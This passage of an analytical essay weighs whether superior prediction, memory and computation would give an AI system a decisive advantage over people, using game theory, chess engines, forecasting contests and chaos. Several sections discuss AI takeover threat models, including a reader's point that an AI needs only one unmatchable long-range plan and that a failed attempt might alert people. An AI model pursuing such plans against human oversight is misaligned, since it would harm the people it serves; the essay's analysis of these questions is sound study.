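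The predictor therefore loses the game because it responds last and is still free to choose, and foresight harms the predictor only when it leads to that position. Foresight also makes it harder to plead ignorance. Schelling noted that a threat has no effect on someone it never reaches, so being out of contact can be an advantage. A driver known to foresee everything can't claim not to have noticed that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel.

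If the game is repeated, a predictor could refuse to swerve in one round to build a reputation. With the payoffs in the table, the crash gives it 1 instead of 2, but it then gets 2 more than before in every later round in which the human swerves. One such round more than makes up for the crash. If the crash kills both drivers, though, there are no later rounds. The human can also try to build the same reputation.

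In a game of chicken where both sides can commit, each has reason to commit first, and if they commit at the same moment they crash. It is unclear whether better prediction would help. An AI system might foresee a person's commitment early enough to commit first, but people must also be able to verify that it has bound itself, and a system that can rewrite its own plans might find it hard to show this.

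In Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken*, an omniscient alien lets a space traveller choose the game. This is a considerable concession, because a predictor with some say over the game would avoid Chicken unless it could move first.

### How much does a longer memory gain?

Game theorists often model a player with limited memory as a finite automaton. In the usual definition, given in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, an automaton has a finite number of states, including a starting state. Each state prescribes an action, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current one and the other players' latest actions. The automaton's size is its number of states. In matching pennies, for example, a two-state automaton can alternate between heads and tails, or copy the opponent's last choice, but it can't do something different on every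 tenth round because it has too few states to count to ten.

Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) studies repeated zero-sum games in which each player picks an automaton up to a given size. As both sizes grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of the same game played once, even if one player's size is a polynomial in the other's, such as n³ states against n. In matching pennies that value is zero. To keep an advantage as the sizes grow, the larger player needs an exponentially larger automaton.

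*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives a sharper result for matching pennies, also called odds and evens. An automaton with about 2ⁿ states, multiplied by some polynomial in n, can defeat every automaton with n states, winning all but finitely many rounds. No automaton with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states can do so.

A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. The smaller player picks a random sequence of n heads and tails and repeats it, using one state for each position. Nobody can predict the first n rounds. After that, an opponent who remembers the whole sequence wins every round, but to remember it, the opponent needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences.

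This gives people little reassurance, because even a huge number of states fits in a small memory. If a person were like an automaton with 100 states, an AI system would need about 2¹⁰⁰ states, a number with 31 digits. But a memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ different states, so 100 states take about 7 bits and 2¹⁰⁰ states take 100 bits. Any computer has 100 bits of memory, which is less than a line of text takes up.

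Counting states also leaves out part of what the smaller player must store. Its 7 bits record only its position in its sequence. The sequence itself takes another 100 bits, which are built into the transition rule and so don't count towards the player's size. The two players are not very different in the total amount they must store.

Time may limit the player with the larger memory more than storage does. Suppose the smaller player uses 40 bits to track its place in a random sequence, which lets it play about a trillion rounds before repeating. Recording the sequence would take about 137 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. But the opponent would first have to watch all of it, which would take 35,000 years at one round per second. A person can get the same protection much more easily by tossing a coin, since that sequence never repeats.

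### When one round is enough

In repeated games with mixed motives, a longer memory can be useless for a different reason. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, won early tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though it is intuitive, as Li and Kendall say in *The effect of memory size on the evolutionary stability of strategies*, that players with longer memories should have the advantage.

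Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a long memory gains a player nothing against an opponent whose fixed strategy depends only on the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way the last round could have gone, so the opponent responds in the same way to any two histories that end in the same outcome. A player with a long memory may cooperate 80% of the time after some of these histories and 20% after others. A player who remembers only the last round can instead cooperate at the long-memory player's average rate after that outcome. Each of the four outcomes then occurs as often in the long run as it would with the longer memory, so the average payoffs are the same.

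The player with the shorter memory can even exploit the other. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. One of the "extortionate" strategies that Press and Dyson discovered cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Probability of cooperating now |
|---|---|
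| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With this strategy, the extortioner's long-run average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does, whatever the opponent does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.91 per round and the extortioner 3.73. Remembering a thousand rounds would not help the opponent do better.

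As in Chicken, the opponent loses out by adapting to someone who won't adapt. It could instead always defect, which would bring both players down to 1. The opponent would then lose 0.91 a round and the extortioner 2.73, so a stubborn opponent may be able to force a change. A reader of teageegeepea's *Extortionate strategy beats tit for tat in iterated prisoner* pointed out that the argument for extortion works only if the extortioner fixes the strategy at the beginning and never changes it. If the extortioner reconsiders after a hundred bad rounds, it is using a memory of a hundred rounds, and the opponent can bargain with the extortioner.

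The result also assumes that the player with the long memory already knows its opponent's strategy, but usually it has to learn it. Estimating one of the four probabilities to within about ten percentage points takes roughly a hundred observations of that situation, so estimating all four takes at least 400 rounds. A player who remembers only the last round can't do this. A good memory also lets a player recognise an opponent who has changed strategy or who returns after a year. An AI system with records of thousands of earlier negotiations might need fewer rounds to learn, because it could compare a new opponent with old ones.

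### Do people with higher test scores win more?

All these results concern idealised players. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested whether people who reason better earn more from a contest. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a half-hour test of completing visual patterns, and split the students in each session into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The students then played ten rounds of a game called the beauty contest in fixed groups of three, knowing which half the other two came from.

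In each round, all three players chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won $6. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so too, everyone chooses 0. But 0 is often a poor choice against real people. If the other two choose 40 and 20, choosing 0 makes the average 20 and the target 14, so the player who chose 20 wins. Choosing 17 would have won. A player therefore does best by predicting how far the others will reason and reasoning slightly further.

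In the first round, higher scorers had no significant advantage. They chose 42.9 on average, against 43.6 for the lower scorers, and in groups that mixed the two they earned only 11 cents more. The gap in the mixed groups then grew, averaging 27 cents per round over the first five rounds and 44 cents over the last five, and reaching 79 cents in the final round. Over all ten rounds, the higher scorers earned $3.56 more. The average player won $20, so the higher scorers earned about $21.78 against $18.22, or roughly a fifth more.

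In the mixed groups, higher and lower scorers chose almost the same numbers on average, so the higher scorers did not win just by choosing lower numbers. Gill and Prowse fitted a model of how many steps ahead players reason, and found that higher scorers reasoned further when their opponents were more able, while lower scorers did not. But even the higher scorers in mixed groups earned $4.61 less than the model's best type of player would have earned in their place.

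An edge of this size is useful but far from decisive, and other evidence makes it less certain that the edge would appear everywhere. Schnusenberg and Gallo's *On Cognitive Ability And Learning In A Beauty Contest* (2011) describes a similar game played by 166 undergraduates in Florida, with nearly the reverse pattern. Scores on a short reasoning test mattered in the first round, when the situation was new, and learning from experience mattered more afterwards. I would give more weight to the Arizona experiment, which was larger and longer and paid cash, because the Florida game lasted only three rounds and its prize was a small improvement in a grade.

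We can't tell from either experiment how large the gap would be between people and a much more capable AI system. The two halves in Arizona differed by an average of 7 points on a 60-question test, a small difference even among people. The test measured abstract reasoning, not memory. Still, the growing gap suggests that even a modest difference in ability can matter more the longer a contest lasts, if the more able side learns faster.

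Better reasoning can also lead players to a worse result. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. Whoever stops gets the larger share of the pot, but the pot grows with every pass. On the last turn a player gains more by stopping, so the other player gains more by stopping on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn, when the pot is smallest. Gill and Prowse mention a field experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which 69% of the chess players who moved first stopped at once, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff, only 4% stopped at once, and no grandmaster did. Skill at looking ahead therefore did not determine how people played.

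### Which contests reward these abilities?

Better prediction helps most in zero-sum contests with many rounds, against opponents who have habits they can't easily hide or abandon. People can randomise where to send a patrol or which tax returns to audit, because these choices are easy to change and the other side doesn't see them in time to respond. They can't do this with the location of a power station. A country can hardly decide at random whether to fight or surrender, although it could choose between two landing beaches that way. When people can't randomise a choice, they are exposed to a good predictor even if they understand the minimax theorem.

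In mixed-motive contests, a better predictor should miss fewer chances to coordinate, though how players divide the gains depends heavily on who can commit. A better memory is most valuable for learning how particular opponents behave, especially if their behavior stays consistent long enough to learn.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on the minimax theorem is that it guarantees that a safe strategy exists, but not that anyone can find it. In matching pennies the strategy is easy to find, because each player can just flip a coin. Chess is also a finite zero-sum game, so each side has a strategy that guarantees it at least the value of the game, but nobody knows what that strategy is, and human players lose to Stockfish. In games as complicated as chess, a machine's edge comes from searching further and judging positions better, and a person can't remove that edge by playing at random.

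## How much does faster reasoning help when every reasoner is limited?

Chess programs beat people by searching further, but no computer can search chess to the end. The economist Herbert Simon thought limits like this should be central to any theory of decisions. Economists of his time usually assumed that people and firms choose the best action open to them. Simon objected that finding the best action takes information, time and computation, and that real decision-makers have limited amounts of all three. He called decision-making under these limits bounded rationality.

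Simon applied the idea of bounded rationality to machines as well as people. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he wrote of "the limited computational powers of men and computers". He said a decision-maker can cope with these limits by simplifying the problem until the best answer is computable, or by keeping a more realistic picture and settling for an answer that is good enough, which he called satisficing. For example, a delivery firm could assume that traffic never changes and find the best route under that assumption, or it could use real traffic data and stop at the first route that gets every parcel delivered by six.

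Some problems can be solved exactly. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* gives the example of finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. A standard method finds this diet, so a faster computer gets the same answer sooner.

Planning problems are usually harder, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. Simon's example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips. At a billion trips per second, a computer would need almost two years to check every trip through 20 cities and nearly ten million years for 25. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 22 cities in the same two years. Simon concluded that problems of this kind exceed the capacity of all computers, "present and prospective".

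### How far ahead can a chess program look?

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. A program that examines every line of play d half-moves deep, where a half-move is one player's turn, has to look at about 35^d positions. If it gets a thousand times more computing power, the number of extra half-moves x it can afford is given by

35^x = 1,000, so x = log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9

A program that could see six half-moves ahead can now see eight.

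Programs can do better by skipping moves that can't matter. Suppose a program playing White has found a decent move and is considering another, but sees that one of Black's replies would win the queen. It can reject that move without looking at Black's other 34 replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice. If the program always tried the best moves first, it would have to examine only about 35^(d/2) positions to look d half-moves ahead, and a thousand times more computation would let it look about 3.9 half-moves further.

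Modern engines also discard moves that merely look bad. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a full search would get no deeper than eight half-moves, maybe ten, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish discards more than 90% of the moves, and in deep searches one version follows only about 1.5 moves per half-move.

| Method | Moves followed per half-move | Extra half-moves from 1,000 times more computation |
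|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 35 | 1.9 |
| Ideal alpha-beta pruning | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Stockfish's selective search | 1.5 | 17 |

The method in the last row sometimes makes Stockfish overlook a short forced checkmate that a full search would have found. It improves play only when the program searches deeply enough. In one of rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, an old-fashioned program called ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched to a depth of four, but only 30% when both searched to a depth of twelve.

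### What is a little extra depth worth?

The two half-moves gained from a thousand times more computation can still help a chess player, who only has to see further than the opponent. rebel13.nl also had Stockfish 9 play against itself with one side searching one half-move deeper. When the shallower side searched to depth 8, the deeper side scored 82% of the points, but from depth 25 onwards it scored only 50% to 55%.

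Thinking time shows the same pattern. Here one copy of Stockfish 9 had twice as long as the other:

| Time for 40 moves (slower side has double) | Games | Score with double time | Gain in Elo points | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 65.1% | 109 | 55% |
| 1 minute | 500 | 61.7% | 83 | 61% |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 59.4% | 66 | 63% |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 56.5% | 45 | 67% |

The last figure rests on only 100 games and could easily be off by 20 points, but the downward trend is clear.

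A larger difference in thinking time gives a larger advantage. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports a match in which one copy of the chess program had eight times as long as the other and scored 561 wins, 434 draws and 5 losses, a gain of 218 Elo points or about 73 per doubling. The slower copy had the same chess knowledge and still lost more than half the games. Whether that edge counts as decisive depends on what the weaker side needs. The slower copy almost never won, but it avoided defeat in more than 40% of the games, which would be enough for a side that only needed a draw, as might be the case for a country that only wants to stay independent.

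Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked at chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power went with 242 more Elo points. At that rate, a thousand times more would add 726 points, enough to score about 98% against the unimproved program, even though it would extend a full search by only two to four half-moves.

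That figure is probably somewhat too high. Programmers were improving their software during the same decades, so some of the gain attributed to hardware may have come from better software. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, expected 200 points from a tenfold increase, which would still give a score of about 97% after a thousandfold increase. A bigger problem is that extra computation helps less as play approaches perfection. According to the Stockfish project, the best engines now draw almost every game against each other from balanced openings. People are far from perfect play in chess, but nobody knows how far they are from it in diplomacy or war.

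Outside games, the same increase in computing power can seem to help much less. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing power improved temperature forecasts three days ahead by a third of a degree. In chess, a player given ten times more computing power scores about 80% against its former self. Steady improvement requires exponential growth in computing power in both cases, but a small difference in quality can decide a chess game, while it gives a farmer only a slightly better forecast.

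Better methods can replace a lot of hardware. *Useful data* puts Stockfish 17 about level with Stockfish 14 in fast games when the older version has six times as much time. The two versions were released only about three years apart (Computer Chess Index, 2026). An AI system that is good at improving its own methods would therefore gain more than its computing budget suggests, although its opponents could copy any methods it failed to keep secret.

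### Does complexity protect people?

Some writers have argued that exponential difficulty prevents AI from becoming very powerful. The technologist Ramez Naam, for example, argued that most interesting real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, probably including designing a better mind. On this view, even a much better machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, and would gain little from doing so.

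Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this argument needs all its steps to hold, and that most of them fail. The argument's first mistake is to assume that an AI system needs exact answers to the worst cases. Simon was right that nobody can check every route for a travelling salesman, but mathematicians have found methods that don't require it. They have solved a problem with 85,900 cities exactly. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007. A delivery company would gain very little from closing that gap.

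People can also sometimes change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

Branwen's most important point is that the outcome of a contest depends on performance relative to rivals. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, if their rules of thumb were better than ours. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who earns an extra 1% a year can end up far richer than everyone else.

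Edges also grow over a match. In 2016 the program Komodo was rated 476 points above the human record, which gives it an expected score of 0.94 per game, and Branwen calculates that it would win a five-game match against the record holder, Magnus Carlsen, about 99.8% of the time. (He treats the expected score as the chance of winning each game, but allowing for draws hardly changes the result.)

I find Branwen's reply to Naam convincing, because a problem's difficulty limits everyone and is little evidence of the gap between two parties trying to solve it. But the reply doesn't show that the gap will be decisive. Branwen's best examples are races and matches, where the winner takes everything. A shipping company that plans its routes 2% better than its competitors will make more money, but the competitors can still run their own lorries. Branwen himself writes that setting limits on an AI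 system's abilities would require a much more detailed analysis, which traces how its performance on particular tasks leads to economic, military or social results. Showing that the system would have a decisive advantage would require the same kind of analysis.

He also points out, correctly, that a powerful system can buy more computers, but this makes the argument partly about money. If the next 242 Elo points take ten times the computation, and the price of computation has stopped falling, those points also cost ten times as much. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason.

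### The same answer, sooner

A fast reasoner can use its extra speed to give a better answer by the same deadline or the same answer earlier. The returns don't diminish in the same way when the goal is an earlier answer. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can do three years of thinking in just over a day.

Most projects also involve waiting, though. If a fraction p of the work is thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

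1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Faster reasoning shortens only the part of a project spent reasoning, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If half the time is spent on thinking and the other half on waiting for deliveries, laboratory tests and other people's replies, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 90% of the time, the project becomes almost ten times as fast. Being twice as fast can be enough to win a race for a patent, but a negotiator who can draft an offer in a second still has to wait for the other side to answer.

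### When simple rules do as well

More computation may also fail to help when there is too little data to support a more complicated model. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules can match or beat complex models when data are few and conditions change. He often cites the example of an investor who divides money equally among the available assets. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated models on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division.

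The statistical reason is that a flexible model fits noise as well as real patterns. Imagine a baker who wants to know how many loaves to expect on each day of the week. The simple method uses one average for all seven days. The flexible method uses a separate average for each day. Suppose that the true daily averages typically differ from the overall average by 10 loaves, and that sales on any particular day typically vary by another 20 loaves for no reason that the baker could discover. After n weeks, the average squared errors in estimating a day's true average are

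simple method: 10² + 20²/(7n)

flexible method: 20²/n

The 10² term comes from the bias of the simple method, which ignores real differences between the days. The other terms are variance, the error from having seen only a few days' sales.

| Weeks of data | Simple method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 129 | 200 |
| 4 | 114 | 100 |
| 10 | 106 | 40 |

With two weeks of data, the baker should ignore the day of the week, even though it matters. With ten weeks, the flexible method is much better. But if customers' habits change completely every two weeks, the baker never gets ten weeks of useful data, and a faster computer won't help.

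People see patterns that aren't there even without a computer. Simon describes experiments in which people had to guess the next symbol in a random sequence of 70% X's and 30% O's. Always guessing X would have been right 70% of the time. Almost everyone looked for a pattern instead and guessed X about 70% of the time, which made them right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists. A machine could do 12 percentage points better than most people here by always guessing X.

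The best test of Gigerenzer's claim is a series of forecasting competitions that the statistician Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Competitors forecast real data series, such as sales or economic statistics, and the organizers compare the forecasts with what happened. In the first competition, with 1,001 series, complicated statistical methods did no better overall than simple ones. The third, with 3,003 series, gave much the same result in 2000. A hybrid of a neural network and a traditional smoothing method won the fourth, in 2018, but all the entries that relied purely on machine learning did worse than a simple average of three standard methods.

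Machine learning won the fifth competition, the M5, in 2020. The winning entry forecast sales at Walmart stores about 22% more accurately than the best of the organizers' standard methods. The M5 had 42,840 related series, so a model could learn from thousands of products how sales respond to weekends, holidays and prices. This fits the baker's calculation, since a flexible method needs plenty of relevant data. But only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best standard method, a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight.

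Wars and major negotiations provide little data to learn from, like the baker's first two weeks and unlike Walmart's sales, because there have been few of them and each differs from the last. An AI system might get around this by learning from related cases, as the M5 winner did. It can also use simple rules where they work best, so Gigerenzer's argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap between people and machines when data are scarce, but not a reason to expect people to have the advantage.

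### What do AI systems actually remember?

Memory can reduce the need for computation, because a player who remembers the answer doesn't have to work it out. Chess programs can use tables that give the result of perfect play for every position with six or fewer pieces. *Useful data* shows that these tables added 14.5 Elo points to Stockfish 6 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15, which could already play most of those endings correctly without them. A gain of 2.7 points raises an expected score of 50% to about 50.4%.

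Language models have nothing as reliable as these tables. Much of what they know is in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. The weights don't store an exact copy of that text, so a model can usually recall a fact that appeared thousands of times but may confuse a rare one with something similar or invent a plausible answer. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model had correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and had answered 37.1% wrongly. The model almost never responded that it didn't know. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the model couldn't look anything up. Weights also contain nothing about events after training.

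A model can get new information from its context, the text it can read while it works. The context has a maximum length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model can miss information in texts well below that maximum. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested this with questions that shared few words with the answer. For example, the text might say that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

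Newer models do better over much longer texts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results from a test in which a model must find a particular one of eight very similar items hidden in a text of a million tokens. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a little over four months earlier. These are the company's own figures. They show very fast progress, but 76% is still well short of perfect recall. Long texts also take a lot of computation. In the standard design, a model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the computation.

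AI systems can also keep external records, such as files, databases and notes from earlier conversations, which can be exact and almost unlimited in size. But the system has to realise that it should search them, find the right entry and notice if it is out of date. An opponent who can edit the records can also mislead it. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) found that commercial chat assistants and long-context models were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember information across many conversations.

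People can search the same records as an AI system, so an archive gives the system an advantage mainly because it can read the records faster. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A model can read them in minutes. In a dispute over a large contract, it could reread the entire correspondence before every reply, while a human negotiator would have to rely on a summary.

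## How much of the future can anyone predict?

A perfect archive helps a forecaster only if the past contains information about the future. Sceptics about AI often argue that it contains too little, and their argument combines three claims:

- Some events are unpredictable for any forecaster, however intelligent.
- In the areas that matter for power, such as politics, trained people already predict about as well as anyone could.
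- This protects people from an AI system.

Physicists can prove that some simple systems are unpredictable, but researchers have to measure how close people are to the limit of what can be predicted in politics. Even if people are close to that limit, an AI system may still gain a decisive advantage over them.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated how far ahead anyone could predict a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat board, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

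Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is round, the ball then hits it at a slightly different angle. If the path is aimed a distance b to the side of the disk's centre, the angle θ is given by b = R sin θ, so an error of d changes θ by d/(R cos θ). The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, which makes its new direction wrong by twice that amount. It then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, where the sideways error is at least

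2L × d/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × d = 5d

because cos θ is never more than 1. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and after N bounces it is at least 5^N × d.

Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five, so an error the size of an atom (about 10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces (5¹² ≈ 244 million). That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the ball's starting position ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 1.4 bounces (log 10 / log 5).

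| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 10.4 |
| 1 atom | 11.9 |

Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much beyond the last row, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Better reasoning doesn't help, since the geometry is already simple.

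In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, but better measurement can still give an advantage in short-range prediction. A pinball player who knows the ball's position to within a micrometre can follow it for six bounces, while one who knows it to within a millimetre can follow it for only two. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people could if it designed better cameras or a more precisely made machine. After fifteen bounces, no player would have an advantage.

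### Why a longer horizon shrinks the edge

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, apply a similar idea to business and politics. They claim that superior information processing helps less the further ahead a forecast or plan reaches. They mainly compare this to weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the margin shrinks until nobody can do better than a simple rule, such as quoting the average for the time of year. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts that point at about ten days.

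As a toy example, suppose that 80% of any difference between today's temperature and the seasonal average carries over to tomorrow, and that the rest of tomorrow's temperature is unpredictable. The best possible forecast for h days ahead is the seasonal average plus 0.8^h times today's difference. Its average squared error is 1 − 0.8^(2h) times that of always forecasting the seasonal average.

| Days ahead | Error of the best possible forecast, relative to quoting the average |
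|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 99% |

One day ahead, the best forecaster easily beats someone who owns an almanac. Ten days ahead, the two are almost level.

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI systems will have their largest advantage in work that someone can evaluate soon after it is done, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They expect a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country, where a strategy may take years to show results. They also cite Swedish army cognitive tests, on which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, compared with about 0.85 for the heads of companies with at least 250 employees and about 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

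The Swedish figures are weak evidence, because boards and voters choose leaders for many qualities besides intelligence. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and another quality, such as charisma, would explain the same pattern. It also argues that good rules of thumb for the distant future are hard to find and hard to use well, so a more intelligent planner could still have better ones. In its view, Barak and Edelman's argument is some evidence that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

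Distance in time is also a poor guide to how hard something is to predict. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while nobody can predict a few seconds of pinball. A company's costs in ten years might be easier to forecast than its share price next week.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay correctly objected that an AI system needs to find only one long-range plan that people can't match, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns doesn't rule out a takeover. But the system would also have to recognise in advance that this plan was the exception. If it couldn't, it would have to gamble, and a failed attempt might alert people.

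### The prediction that people are near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many others, they argue, people are already close to the irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that no forecaster could remove with the information obtainable. They name two such areas, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting, and are especially confident of this if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

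Narayanan and Kapoor offer the clearest test on record of the claim that people are near the limit of prediction, because they specify the tasks and the opponents. They admit that the test is still imprecise, because people have well-known minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration (for example, giving an 80% chance to events that happen 60% of the time), and it is unclear how much allowance to make for these.

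The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions as already falsified or soon to be. But if people are near the limit of what can be predicted, a good AI forecaster should catch up with them and then stop improving, so parity doesn't settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would clearly fail if AI forecasters became much more accurate than people.

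Measuring the distance to the limit is difficult because irreducible error can't be observed directly. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Suppose the best obtainable information puts the chance of an event at p, and a forecaster says q. The forecaster's expected score is

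p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Better forecasting can reduce (q − p)², where q is the forecast and p is the true probability, but not the irreducible error, p(1 − p). If p is 70%, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% scores 0.22. But nobody knows p, so an average score of 0.22 could come from a mediocre forecast of a fairly predictable event or an excellent forecast of a less predictable one.

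The limit on prediction can also change as new information becomes available. Spectators have a 50–50 chance of calling a coin toss, but someone with a camera fast enough to track the coin's spin could do better. An AI system that finds new sources of information could reduce errors that nobody could reduce before.

### What simple models can already do

If much more sophisticated methods barely beat simple ones, that suggests that little predictable structure is left to find. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, tested this with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. They compared the markets with two kinds of statistical model. The simplest made the same forecast every time, such as a 58% chance that the home team would win any game of American football. The other used two or three easily available facts.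 For football, it put the home team's chance of winning at

0.58 + (A − B)/2

where A and B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors had won. A home team that had won 12 of its last 16 games, playing visitors who had won 8, would have about a 70% chance. For films, the model used the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches in the week before the opening.

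| What they predicted | Same forecast every time | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of victory in football | off by 14.5 points | off by 13.7 points | off by 13.3 points |
| Opening weekend revenue of films | off by a factor of 6.7 | off by a factor of 2.0 | off by a factor of 1.9 |

These are root mean squared errors, which count large misses more heavily than small ones. Goel and colleagues measured the film errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them to factors. On Goel and colleagues' original measures, the market beat the simple model by 3% for football and 6% for films. In baseball, the two had the same error to two decimal places.

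Sport may be a special case, because leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues therefore looked separately at football games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. The two markets they studied were off by 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the simple model by 13.5.

The film results show that sophisticated methods can add little even when an outcome is fairly predictable. Two facts about a film removed most of the error, and bettors with money or reputation at stake then improved the predictions only slightly. This is encouraging for people facing an AI system, because easily available information provided most of the accuracy that anyone achieved. But better predictions may still be possible, because both markets combined the judgements of people, who may all have missed the same things.

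Predictions about individual lives look less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used detailed data on thousands of American families, from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams entered, and the organisers tested their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The organisers reported in 2020 that the best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. These entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

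Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the same long-running study to find out why life outcomes are so hard to predict. They think the reasons they found may apply broadly. Which reasons are most common matters a great deal, because better data would fix only some of them. A survey may overlook a grandmother who helps with homework every evening, which better data would fix, but nothing recorded when a child is nine can reveal a car accident at twelve.

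Some evidence suggests that better data would help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used childhood essays by British people born in 1958. Predictions based on the essays came close to, or beat, those based on genetic data or expert assessment, so the essays evidently contained information that those sources had missed. But cognitive ability and education are probably more stable than a family's risk of eviction, so this doesn't show that better data would improve the Fragile Families results by much.

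### Some people see much further than others

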